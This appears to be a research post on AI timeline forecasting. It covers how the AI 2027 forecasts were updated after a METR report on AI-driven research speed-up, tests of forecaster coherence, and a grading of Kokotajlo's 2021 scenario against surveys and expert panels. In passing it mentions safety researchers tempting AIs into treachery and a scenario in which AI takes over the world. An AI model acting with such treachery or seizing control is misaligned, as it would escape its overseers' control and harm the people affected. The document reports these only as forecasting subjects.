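Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, a 1.7x speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance. The team first filtered the model, keeping only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. When the team also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly than in most runs that reach 1.7x by November.

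Filtering is the correct way to update if the model is right and only its inputs were uncertain. But a result this unlikely is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster was 80% sure the model was roughly right, and that such a speed-up had a 25% chance of happening if the model was wrong. The probability that the model is right and the speed-up happens is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, and the probability that the model is wrong and it happens is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Once the speed-up has happened, the chance that the model is wrong is 0.05/0.082, or about 61%. If it is wrong, the surviving runs may have reached 1.7x for reasons that don't apply to the real world, and their later dates would be unreliable.

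In the median surviving run, for example, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched that of a typical human researcher. Some outside evidence supports this. In August, Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models in November to design new evaluations of AI, it found little sign of good judgment.

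The team therefore also tried simpler methods:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, filtered for 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
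| Speed-ups that staff report for their own work | Mid-2028 |

All the authors concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down much. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The methods agree fairly well, but nearly all the evidence behind them comes from one company, and most of the simple ones don't allow for AI speeding up research further.

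The team called its search for the model's faults "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions. It considered both badly chosen inputs and faults in the model's structure, and one of the leading possible faults was how the model treats coding just before full automation. Halstead had pointed out other weaknesses in August. Nobody had updated the data on computing power and spending since the previous December, and there were rumours of a backlog of unused gains in pretraining, the first stage of training, which could push progress above trend in 2026. If such a backlog explains much of the acceleration, less of it is due to AI, and it may end when the backlog runs out. It would have helped to state in August what evidence would show that each weakness mattered.

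### What outsiders could check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR was allowed to say when Anthropic had done so and whether the report's conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how the company sped up its research would help a competitor. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

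The cuts affect the two inputs to the 1.7x figure very differently. Anyone can look at the public curve behind the 1.9x, and several people have. For the 80% share, readers mostly have to trust METR, whose staff themselves found that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This matters because the share has a large effect on the result:

| Total speed-up | Share due to AI | AI-driven speed-up |
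|---|---|---|
| 1.9x (METR's main estimate) | 80% | 1.72x |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x |
| 1.63x (a jump plus a steeper trend) | 80% | 1.50x |
| 1.4x (models from all developers included) | 80% | 1.32x |
| 2.8x (top of the confidence interval) | 80% | 2.44x |

The 1.4x comes from METR's own report, according to Bot Mutiny. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

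The 1.63x comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), where the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph with the help of an AI model. The public points also fit a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump from a larger model would be a one-off gain, so extending it as a trend would make the forecast dates too early. dprkay also noted that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report named hiring as one of the main causes. Even so, dprkay's best guess was that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had recently become 2 times as fast. Mowshowitz thought that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably believe in a jump with no later acceleration, but that Anthropic's internal models ruled this out. Adding the newest of them had raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

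METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though Anthropic removed the evidence for this too. Outsiders can later check the cause indirectly. If AI caused the acceleration, Anthropic's models should keep improving at least as fast through 2027 without an unusual increase in computing power or staff. If the cause was a backlog or a single larger model, progress should fall back towards the old rate.

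### Replies to the November forecast

Most of the early replies accepted that the dates should move earlier but disagreed about how far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also thought many of the updates were "people fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and several weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Opus 5.5. On this view, a forecaster who moved by more than a year in November had ignored or underweighted those statements. The team could reply that METR's confirmation was new evidence because companies have reasons to exaggerate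 and METR doesn't. That justifies some of the change, but the team had counted company researchers' predictions as evidence in April, so it presumably gave them some weight.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought made a more detailed objection. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated the date when AI fully automates AI research from what happens afterwards, and updated strongly on the first but only moderately on the second. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on a loop with three links:

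- Better AI does more research work. Davidson now thought this link much stronger than before.
- More research work raises total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. Here he changed his mind only slightly, because a 2x speed-up doesn't show whether the shortage would stop progress at several times today's pace.
- More research effort produces better AI. He thought this link a bit stronger.

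The recent acceleration matters even to someone who doubts that AI caused it. If AI added little research work, and hiring and computing power for experiments did not speed up either, then the same effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third link. Davidson was less convinced of a runaway acceleration than the *AI 2027* team seemed to be. His version of the update is easier to check later than a single new date because it shows which belief changed and by roughly how much.

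### When a date should slip

A forecaster's date can keep moving later without any mistake, although critics often treat this as a sign of bad forecasting. Suppose a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is then about 6.6 years, however long people have already waited. A forecaster who knows this would give a median of mid-2031 at the start of 2025 and, if the milestone hadn't arrived a year later, mid-2032. The median would keep moving a year later for each year that passed without the milestone.

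The probability of a fixed event behaves differently. At the start of 2025, the same forecaster gives a 47% chance that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.9⁶). If 2025 passes without it, the chance falls to 41%, and if it arrives, the chance rises to 100%. Weighted by their likelihood, these two outcomes average 0.9 × 41% + 0.1 × 100%, which is still 47%. The forecaster can expect a small fall in most years, offset by a rare large rise. A forecaster who expects next year's probability to be lower on average should already have lowered today's.

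A slipping median is suspicious when it moves further than the forecaster's own probabilities imply. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 2% chance of arriving in the coming year, and 11% a year around the median. If the year passes without the milestone, the median should move later by about a month, because only two percentage points of probability have been ruled out. A full year's slip would need another reason. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by three and a half. The passage of nine months explains little of either change. The rest has to come from the reasons in the log, such as the corrected model, which people can debate on their merits.

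Several changes in the same direction can also be a sign that a forecaster is reacting to news a little at a time. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved earlier four times up to 2022, later four times up to January 2026, and then earlier three times, so it reversed direction twice in ten opportunities. If each direction were a coin toss, two or fewer reversals would happen about 5% of the time. This fits Mowshowitz's complaint about delayed updating, but the evidence is weak. Kokotajlo's last two moves later were small and close together, and counting them as one raises the figure to 9%. Some slippage towards later dates is also normal, as the constant 10% shows, and medians don't have to obey the rule that applies to probabilities.

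### Augenblick and Rabin's test

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out a better test, which needs only a record of someone's probabilities for one event. It compares how much the probability has moved with how much uncertainty the movement has removed. For a probability p, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at 50%, the most uncertain point, and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change and adding up the squares. For a forecaster whose updates are coherent, the two are equal on average:

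expected squared movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

To prove this, let p₀ be today's probability and p₁ the next one. A coherent forecaster cannot expect to move in either direction, so E[p₁] = p₀. The expected squared change, E[(p₁ − p₀)²], therefore equals E[p₁²] − p₀². The expected fall in uncertainty is p₀ − p₀² − E[p₁] + E[p₁²], which also equals E[p₁²] − p₀² because E[p₁] = p₀. The expected squared change and the expected fall in uncertainty are equal at every later step too, so their totals are equal.

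For the milestone with a 10% yearly chance, the forecaster starts at 47%. The squared change in the forecast is about 0.282 if the milestone arrives in 2025 and 0.0035 if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.031, the same as the expected fall in uncertainty.

Movement can be measured by adding up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. A coherent forecaster who starts at 40% should expect a total of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 by the time the question is answered and no uncertainty remains. If a forecaster's probabilities move much more than expected over many questions, the forecaster is probably overreacting to weak evidence. Too little movement suggests underreaction, such as staying at 40% for years and then jumping to the answer when everybody knows it. A late jump is fine if there was no earlier evidence.

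### Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027

Kokotajlo's probability that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027 was about 40% when *AI 2027* came out, and fell to about 20% as his median moved to 2030. In November 2026 the authors' probabilities for the same deadline ranged from 35% to 65%. His was probably towards the top, since he had been the one expecting the fastest progress. The fall from 40% to 20% contributes 0.2² = 0.04 of movement, and the total depends on where in the range he was:

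| November probability | Total movement | Fall in uncertainty since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| 65% | 0.24 | 0.01 |

In every case his probability moved much further than the fall in uncertainty would justify on average. At 65%, it would already have moved as much as a coherent forecaster expects over the whole life of the question, with more than a year left and almost as much uncertainty as at the start. Taken alone, this looks like overreaction, either when he moved down in 2025 or when he moved up in 2026.

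However, the rule is about averages, and a coherent forecaster can sometimes follow a path like this. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 20% on 100 questions, the event happens in 20 of them. If the forecaster later reaches 65% on some of those questions, the event must happen in 65% of that group, so the group can contain at most 31 questions (0.65 × 31 ≈ 20). By the same reasoning, at most 75% of questions that start at 40% will ever fall to 20%. The chance of going from 40% to 20% to 65% is therefore at most 0.75 × 0.31, or about 23%. For a path that ends at 35%, the limit is 43%. So the test gives some reason to suspect overreaction, but many honest forecasters would have a path like this in their records. People are also more likely to examine a forecast that has swung widely than one that hasn't, so a striking path is even weaker evidence of overreaction.

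A fair test needs many questions. If total movement on a single question typically differs from its expected value by about 0.2, it would take around 64 independent questions for an average excess of 0.05 to be twice its standard error. Sixty-four questions about AI timelines wouldn't be enough, because they aren't independent, and a single METR report can move all of them on the same day.

A more basic problem with Kokotajlo's series is that the question changed. The November figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in 2025 the team had not settled on any such condition. Suppose his November figure was 65%, and he saw a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push AGI past the deadline, equally likely whether AI was advancing fast or slowly. His probability that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, with or without a slowdown, would then be 52%, and the total movement would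 fall from 0.24 to 0.14. Nearly half of the apparent movement could thus come from the new wording.

The size of this correction can be forecast too. In December, Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reported a panel's forecasts of how much governments and companies might slow AI down. Adding the panel's figures to the November timelines delayed the median for TED-AI by 7 to 9 months. The calculation assumed that a slowdown was equally likely at every speed of progress. If governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing fast, the correction should be larger for early dates.

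The condition may also leave the question without an answer. On 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) repeated the team's call for a pause. If a pause happened, the November probabilities would never reach 0% or 100%, and nobody could complete the test. An unconditional probability, recorded at every update, could be checked at the end of 2027 whatever governments do.

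## How accurate AI scenarios have been compared with surveys, panels and models

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, covers 2022 to 2026, a period that is almost over, while his probabilities for 2027 can't be scored until that year ends. Both Kokotajlo and an outside grader have checked the scenario's claims. During the years it covers, other people made forecasts about AI using surveys, expert panels and quantitative models. Some of them answered the same questions, which gives a rough idea of whether writing a scenario made forecasts more accurate.

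### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, claim by claim

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (Spicer, February 2025) selected and graded 35 claims from the scenario's first three chapters.

| Chapter | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Spicer's bottom row has 8 and 6 in the last two columns, but the rows above it add up to 9 and 7. Overall, 54% of the claims were simply right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and went mostly by intuition. He changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was then writing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

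Some of the claims were easy, such as "the hype is building" in 2022, so Spicer rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). He multiplied this by a correctness score from 0 to 2 and got an average of 3.37. The average for correctness alone was 1.43. Dividing the first average by the second gives an average difficulty of about 2.4, weighted by correctness. The claims that earned Kokotajlo his points were therefore typically between expert consensus (2) and "speculative but on trend" (3). This is a more modest result than Scott Alexander's "He got it all right" in *Introducing AI 2027*, which Alexander took back in the next sentence. However, someone rating difficulty in 2025 already knows about ChatGPT, and may find a claim from 2021 more obvious than it was.

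In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the whole scenario with Kokotajlo. The next table lists the main claims and how Kokotajlo, Collier and Spicer assessed them.

| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue pays back the cost of training the biggest models within about a year | Right: OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $2 billion by the end of 2023 |
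| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and nobody trains anything substantially bigger than the year before | About right on the number; companies did train some bigger models |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the American controls came in late 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories begin to ease the chip shortage | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
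| 2024 | AI propaganda surges | Mostly wrong, as far as anyone can tell |
| 2024 | Kamala Harris wins the presidential election | Wrong |
| 2025 | Developers make AIs run for longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of several models | Right |
| 2025 | AI matches human experts at the strategy game Diplomacy | Happened in 2022 |
| 2025 | Safety researchers tempt AIs into treachery, and the results are confusing | Right |
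| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious tasks | Right |
| 2026 | AI hasn't sped up world economic growth | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Too low: Kokotajlo puts it in the billions |
| 2026 | The internet splits into separate political territories | Wrong |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Partly right |

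The Harris prediction is easy to miss because it is only half a clause about political campaigns. Graders also disagree about some predictions. Spicer thought the claim that nobody would train anything substantially bigger was among the most impressive in the scenario, while Collier counted it as at least partly a miss. Spicer rated the prediction that the hype would fade in 2024 as one of the worst, but a commenter under his post thought it was "completely on the money".

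A claim can also be right for the wrong reason. Kokotajlo expected useful AI agents to come from training language models to play games, first Diplomacy and then video games. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He told Collier that he hadn't considered how expensive it would be for a model to process the images in a video game, or how little revenue it would bring in. The scenario still gets full credit for predicting roughly when agents would arrive, but the mechanism matters as much as the date when a forecaster builds later chapters on an earlier one.

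*What 2026 looks like* also stops just before the boldest part of Kokotajlo's forecast. In a later note under the story, he explained that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world, and that the story would probably have reached a technological singularity in about 2028 or 2029. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI in 20 years or more had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading. A good grade for 2022–2026 is therefore much weaker evidence about his forecasts of takeoff, which he had left out, than about his forecasts of chatbots and agents. When Collier asked how far his record should make her believe *AI 2027*, which looked fewer years ahead but had more technological changes to get right, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

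### Why the political claims did worse

Most of the clear failures in the table are about politics or culture. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this pattern is general and becoming more important. (Alpha is an investor's word for an edge over the market.) People like Kokotajlo got their edge by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks AI's future will depend more on whether the United States and China negotiate, how Democrats come to think about the risks, whether job losses cause a backlash, and similar questions for which there is no graph to extend. Nardo's example from *AI 2027* is the failed forecast about China's AI companies, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing with each other.

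The propaganda forecast shows how extending a trend can go wrong. In 2021, Kokotajlo thought that American technology companies were using their moderation decisions to push public debate to the left. He assumed that this would continue with better AI, and predicted a backlash in which conservatives and religious groups would build separate internets. Instead, he told Collier, it became uncool for companies to do this, and some switched sides and supported Donald Trump. Political trends can reverse because people tire of them, but the growth in computing power used to train AI had no similar reason to reverse.

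Kokotajlo isn't sure he was wrong, however, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He thought the effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he had predicted. This makes the gap in accuracy between technical and political claims a little hard to measure, since some of the political claims count as wrong only because nobody can observe whether they came true. The political claims were also more daring. "The Mormons create their own internet stack" would have been remarkable to get right, and every claim that Spicer marked as plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

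A longer record gives Nardo some support. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each issue with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them publicly a year later. Counting a partial success as half, its predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on geopolitics. There were just four geopolitics predictions, though, and the six about policy scored 67%. Together, these ten predictions about governments scored 55%, against 67% for the 26 about companies and research, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

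Nardo also thinks that forecasts are getting vaguer, because *What 2026 looks like* had one story while *AI 2027* came with wide distributions and two endings. This is the least convincing part of the argument. Kokotajlo also had uncertain timelines in 2021, with a median of about 2029, but he published the story without them. *AI 2027* is more detailed, and publishing the uncertainty with it was an improvement.

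If Nardo is right about politics, the technical forecasts will be affected too. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. That assumption would hardly have mattered in 2021, when no government was considering a slowdown. By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for one, so a forecaster who projected the technical trends perfectly could still get the year wrong.

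### The same questions, answered by different methods

Todd's October 2026 comparison, the widest so far, covers about 18 months. In his account, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd also scored his own forecasts, since he had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in August 2025. The panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

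| Question | Who forecast it | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OSWorld score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
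| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the expert panel | August 2025 or later | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | *AI 2027* (original model) | April 2025 | About 3 working weeks | Probably much shorter |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
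| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Survey of AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Expert panel | August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030 | September 2026 |

The benchmark rows don't show either method to be more accurate. Epoch AI found that the 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers, and about METR's RE-Bench. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, both the survey and *AI 2027* were too high. One reason the respondents gave for their SWE-bench forecast was that benchmark scores usually rise quickly in the middle of their range, and the best score was already 72%.

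These respondents had a similar outlook to *AI 2027*. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. Because they shared this outlook but only had to fill in numbers, comparing their forecasts with the scenario's is a good test of what the story added. On benchmarks, at least, the story doesn't seem to have added much accuracy.

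Revenue is the clearest case where *AI 2027*, which critics had called absurdly aggressive, forecast too low, as did nearly everyone else. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that they were already at $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a current figure of $4.7 billion that was partly four months old, when the right figure was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times in a year, which would have led to about $22 billion from the right starting point. The outcome was 1.4 times that. For *AI 2027*, the outcome was 1.7 times the forecast, but over 17 months, or about 1.5 times per year. With these adjustments, the survey and the scenario were wrong by nearly the same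 amount.

The panel underestimated time horizons, and *AI 2027* probably overestimated them. The 80% time horizon passed three hours in April 2026. If it has doubled every four months since, it is about 12 hours in December. The panel's forecast of three hours would then be too low by a factor of 4, and the scenario's forecast of three working weeks (120 hours) would be too high by a factor of 10. Todd's forecast of six hours would be the closest. METR has trouble measuring the best models, so the true figure could be quite different from 12 hours. But the scenario would be closer than the panel only if the true figure were above 19 hours, with error measured in doublings, which seems natural for a quantity that grows this way.

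In spring 2026, the panel again forecast slower progress than the recent trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes only 1.4 doublings, so the experts' answer implies about three years per doubling, compared with four months in the recent trend. Some experts may not have seen April's result yet, or may have doubted that anyone would manage to measure eight hours, but these reasons don't easily explain a three-year doubling time.

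### Mathematics

Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Scores on FrontierMath rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that in 2025 only 23% of LEAP's experts thought AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

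In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize for the first solution. In December 2024, AI Impacts had asked AI researchers when AI would do something like this, and their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that all the respondents had published at the field's top venues. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked a panel of 277 experts an easier question between 18 August and 15 September 2025, in which AI only had to give substantial help. The panel gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2030.

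If both groups thought the chance was the same every year, the event should have surprised them about equally, although a median that is wrong by 28 years sounds far worse than a 20% chance of something that then happened. A 50% chance by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026, and a 20% chance by the end of 2030 implies about 4% for the first year after the panel answered. This is only one event, and 4% events do happen, but Todd's own 7% by the end of 2027 was also low, and the FrontierMath scores also suggested that forecasts were too low.

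The forecasters' misses on mathematics don't show how to correct their forecasts for AGI. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The panel's underestimates of benchmark results may not justify moving its date much earlier. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and a question about every occupation may have more in common with those questions than with FrontierMath.

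Answers to questions this large depend heavily on wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When they asked about the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although the two events ought to come at about the same time. Wording has also caused problems for panels. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to rewrite one of its headline results because the question had asked people to predict other people's judgements, but the write-up had treated their answers as ordinary probabilities.

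### Other forecasts with public grades

The State of AI Report has the longest run of regular public grades among these forecasts. It lists 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. The latest batch had the lowest share of full hits, with two out of ten. Since the forecasters grade themselves and rated half of that batch "partial", it helps that they publish a justification for every verdict.

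The report's misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. This didn't happen in time, but it soon looked plausible. A prediction with a one-year deadline fails in such a case, whereas a scenario that runs a year late is graded on its pace of progress and gets some credit. This is one reason not to compare the report's 48% with Spicer's 54%. Another is that the report deliberately predicts unlikely events, such as a particular merger falling through.

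The scorecard for Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* shows a similar gap between technology and everything else. Investment has grown even faster than Aschenbrenner predicted. The clear failure was the prediction that open-source models would fade and that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind. The very best models are still proprietary, but the essay's policy advice, which is largely about locking down the laboratories, depends on a lead of more than a few months.

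Graders have also marked Aschenbrenner down for predicting annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, because the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The prediction was almost exactly right if it meant the combined revenue of several companies, but it failed if it meant the revenue of one. Revenue was growing too fast for a grade given four months before the deadline to be reliable.

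Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) used a model instead of a story to forecast transformative AI. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train one, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and then forecast when someone would be able to afford it. The median was around 2050. In a retrospective, Scott Alexander found that Cotra had been close on the price of computing power and on how much companies would spend, and so had roughly predicted the boom in data centres. The large error was in how fast algorithms would improve, which Cotra put at 30% a year when the true figure was nearer 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% to a factor of 243. The 30% came mainly from one paper about an old image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

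Kokotajlo wrote in *What 2026 looks like*, his 2021 scenario, that he was basically using the forecasts from Cotra's model for the cost of computing power and for algorithms, except that he expected both to improve about 50% faster in the near term. The scenario and the model are therefore not really rivals, and some of the scenario's accuracy comes from the model. Kokotajlo mostly added guesses about what people would do with the larger AIs, such as having them write notes to themselves before answering, and those guesses held up very well.

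AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, only one of the five settled predictions had come true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and an older one that radiologists would be obsolete. A list of loud predictions will include many wrong ones, because careful predictions rarely get much attention. The ledger also counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, while the AI Futures Project judged its own statement about the same year, that AIs would "function more like employees", to be fairly accurate.

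### Famous scenarios and forgotten ones

Selection can also work in a forecaster's favour. People talk about Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario because it was accurate. He wrote it for a workshop, and his employer wanted a collection of such stories. If 20 people had written one, each with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, there would have been about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one did, and people would now be talking about that scenario.

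Other dated scenarios that link to Kokotajlo's include *The next decades might be wild* (December 2022), *What 2025 looks like* (May 2023) and *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026). Nobody seems to have published a grading of any of them, although 2025 ended almost a year ago. Grading *What 2025 looks like* would take about an hour, as Spicer's grading did. A dozen such gradings would be better evidence of whether scenarios work than another careful look at Kokotajlo's.

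*AI 2027* is better evidence in this respect because it was famous from the week it came out, before anyone knew how accurate it would be, and Kokotajlo already had a reputation to lose. Events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, so luck is a less convincing explanation for his record than it was when there was only one scenario to judge.

Even so, these records are weaker evidence than the number of correct claims suggests, because related claims tend to succeed or fail together. If chatbots had flopped in 2022, Spicer's claims about hype, revenue, investment and new startups would all have failed. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of claims n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the typical correlation between two of them. With a modest correlation of 0.2, Spicer's 35 claims are equivalent to 35/7.8, or about 4.5, independent ones. The margin of error on the 54% would then be more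 than twice as wide as if the claims were independent. A survey about one year of AI has the same weakness, because a single breakthrough can change the results on all five benchmarks.

A story also has no probabilities to score. Getting 19 of 35 claims right is impressive if the author gave each a 20% chance, and poor if he gave each 90%, but Kokotajlo gave no such figures in 2021. By contrast, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten predictions, each with a probability of 80% or 20%, and its author graded them in August. Forecasts that look reasonable can still score badly. The AI Digest respondents gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65%, respectively, that OpenAI would raise its official level of risk in three areas, and it raised all three. Their average squared error is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²)/3, or about 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every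 time.

AI has progressed quickly in the last few years, which makes anyone who tends to predict fast progress look accurate, even if their reasons were bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* studied forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, and found that superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher on three tests than they had expected, and that superforecasters were more surprised than the experts. Superforecasters' caution and attention to base rates usually help them, but may have made their AI forecasts worse. If AI progress had stalled for a decade, they would probably have been more accurate than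 Kokotajlo.

Forecasting errors were less one-sided in earlier periods. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers estimated dates for 32 milestones, and concluded that at first sight the researchers had been "just right" about the overall speed of progress. Open Philanthropy's analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In 2025, forecasters instead underestimated one economic indicator, AI companies' revenue.

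Kokotajlo's accuracy seems to have come from more than expecting fast progress. He correctly predicted that several things would not happen, such as faster economic growth by 2026, and Spicer thought the scenario was, if anything, too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do. Believing in short timelines also evidently did little to help people predict a single year, even one of fast progress. Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could be chance.

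A fairer comparison would put the same questions to every kind of forecaster on the day a scenario comes out. This used to be expensive, since a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. It is now much cheaper because AI forecasters equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Whoever publishes the next scenario could have an AI assign a probability to every dated claim in it the same day. It is less clear how well AIs can judge what would follow if an earlier event in the scenario came true, and Alexander lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

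## Evidence from outside AI, and joining scenarios to probability questions

Dated AI scenarios have a record of only about five years, and AI progressed quickly in each of those years. Forecasts about other technologies and world politics go back much further, and for some of them every deadline has passed.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

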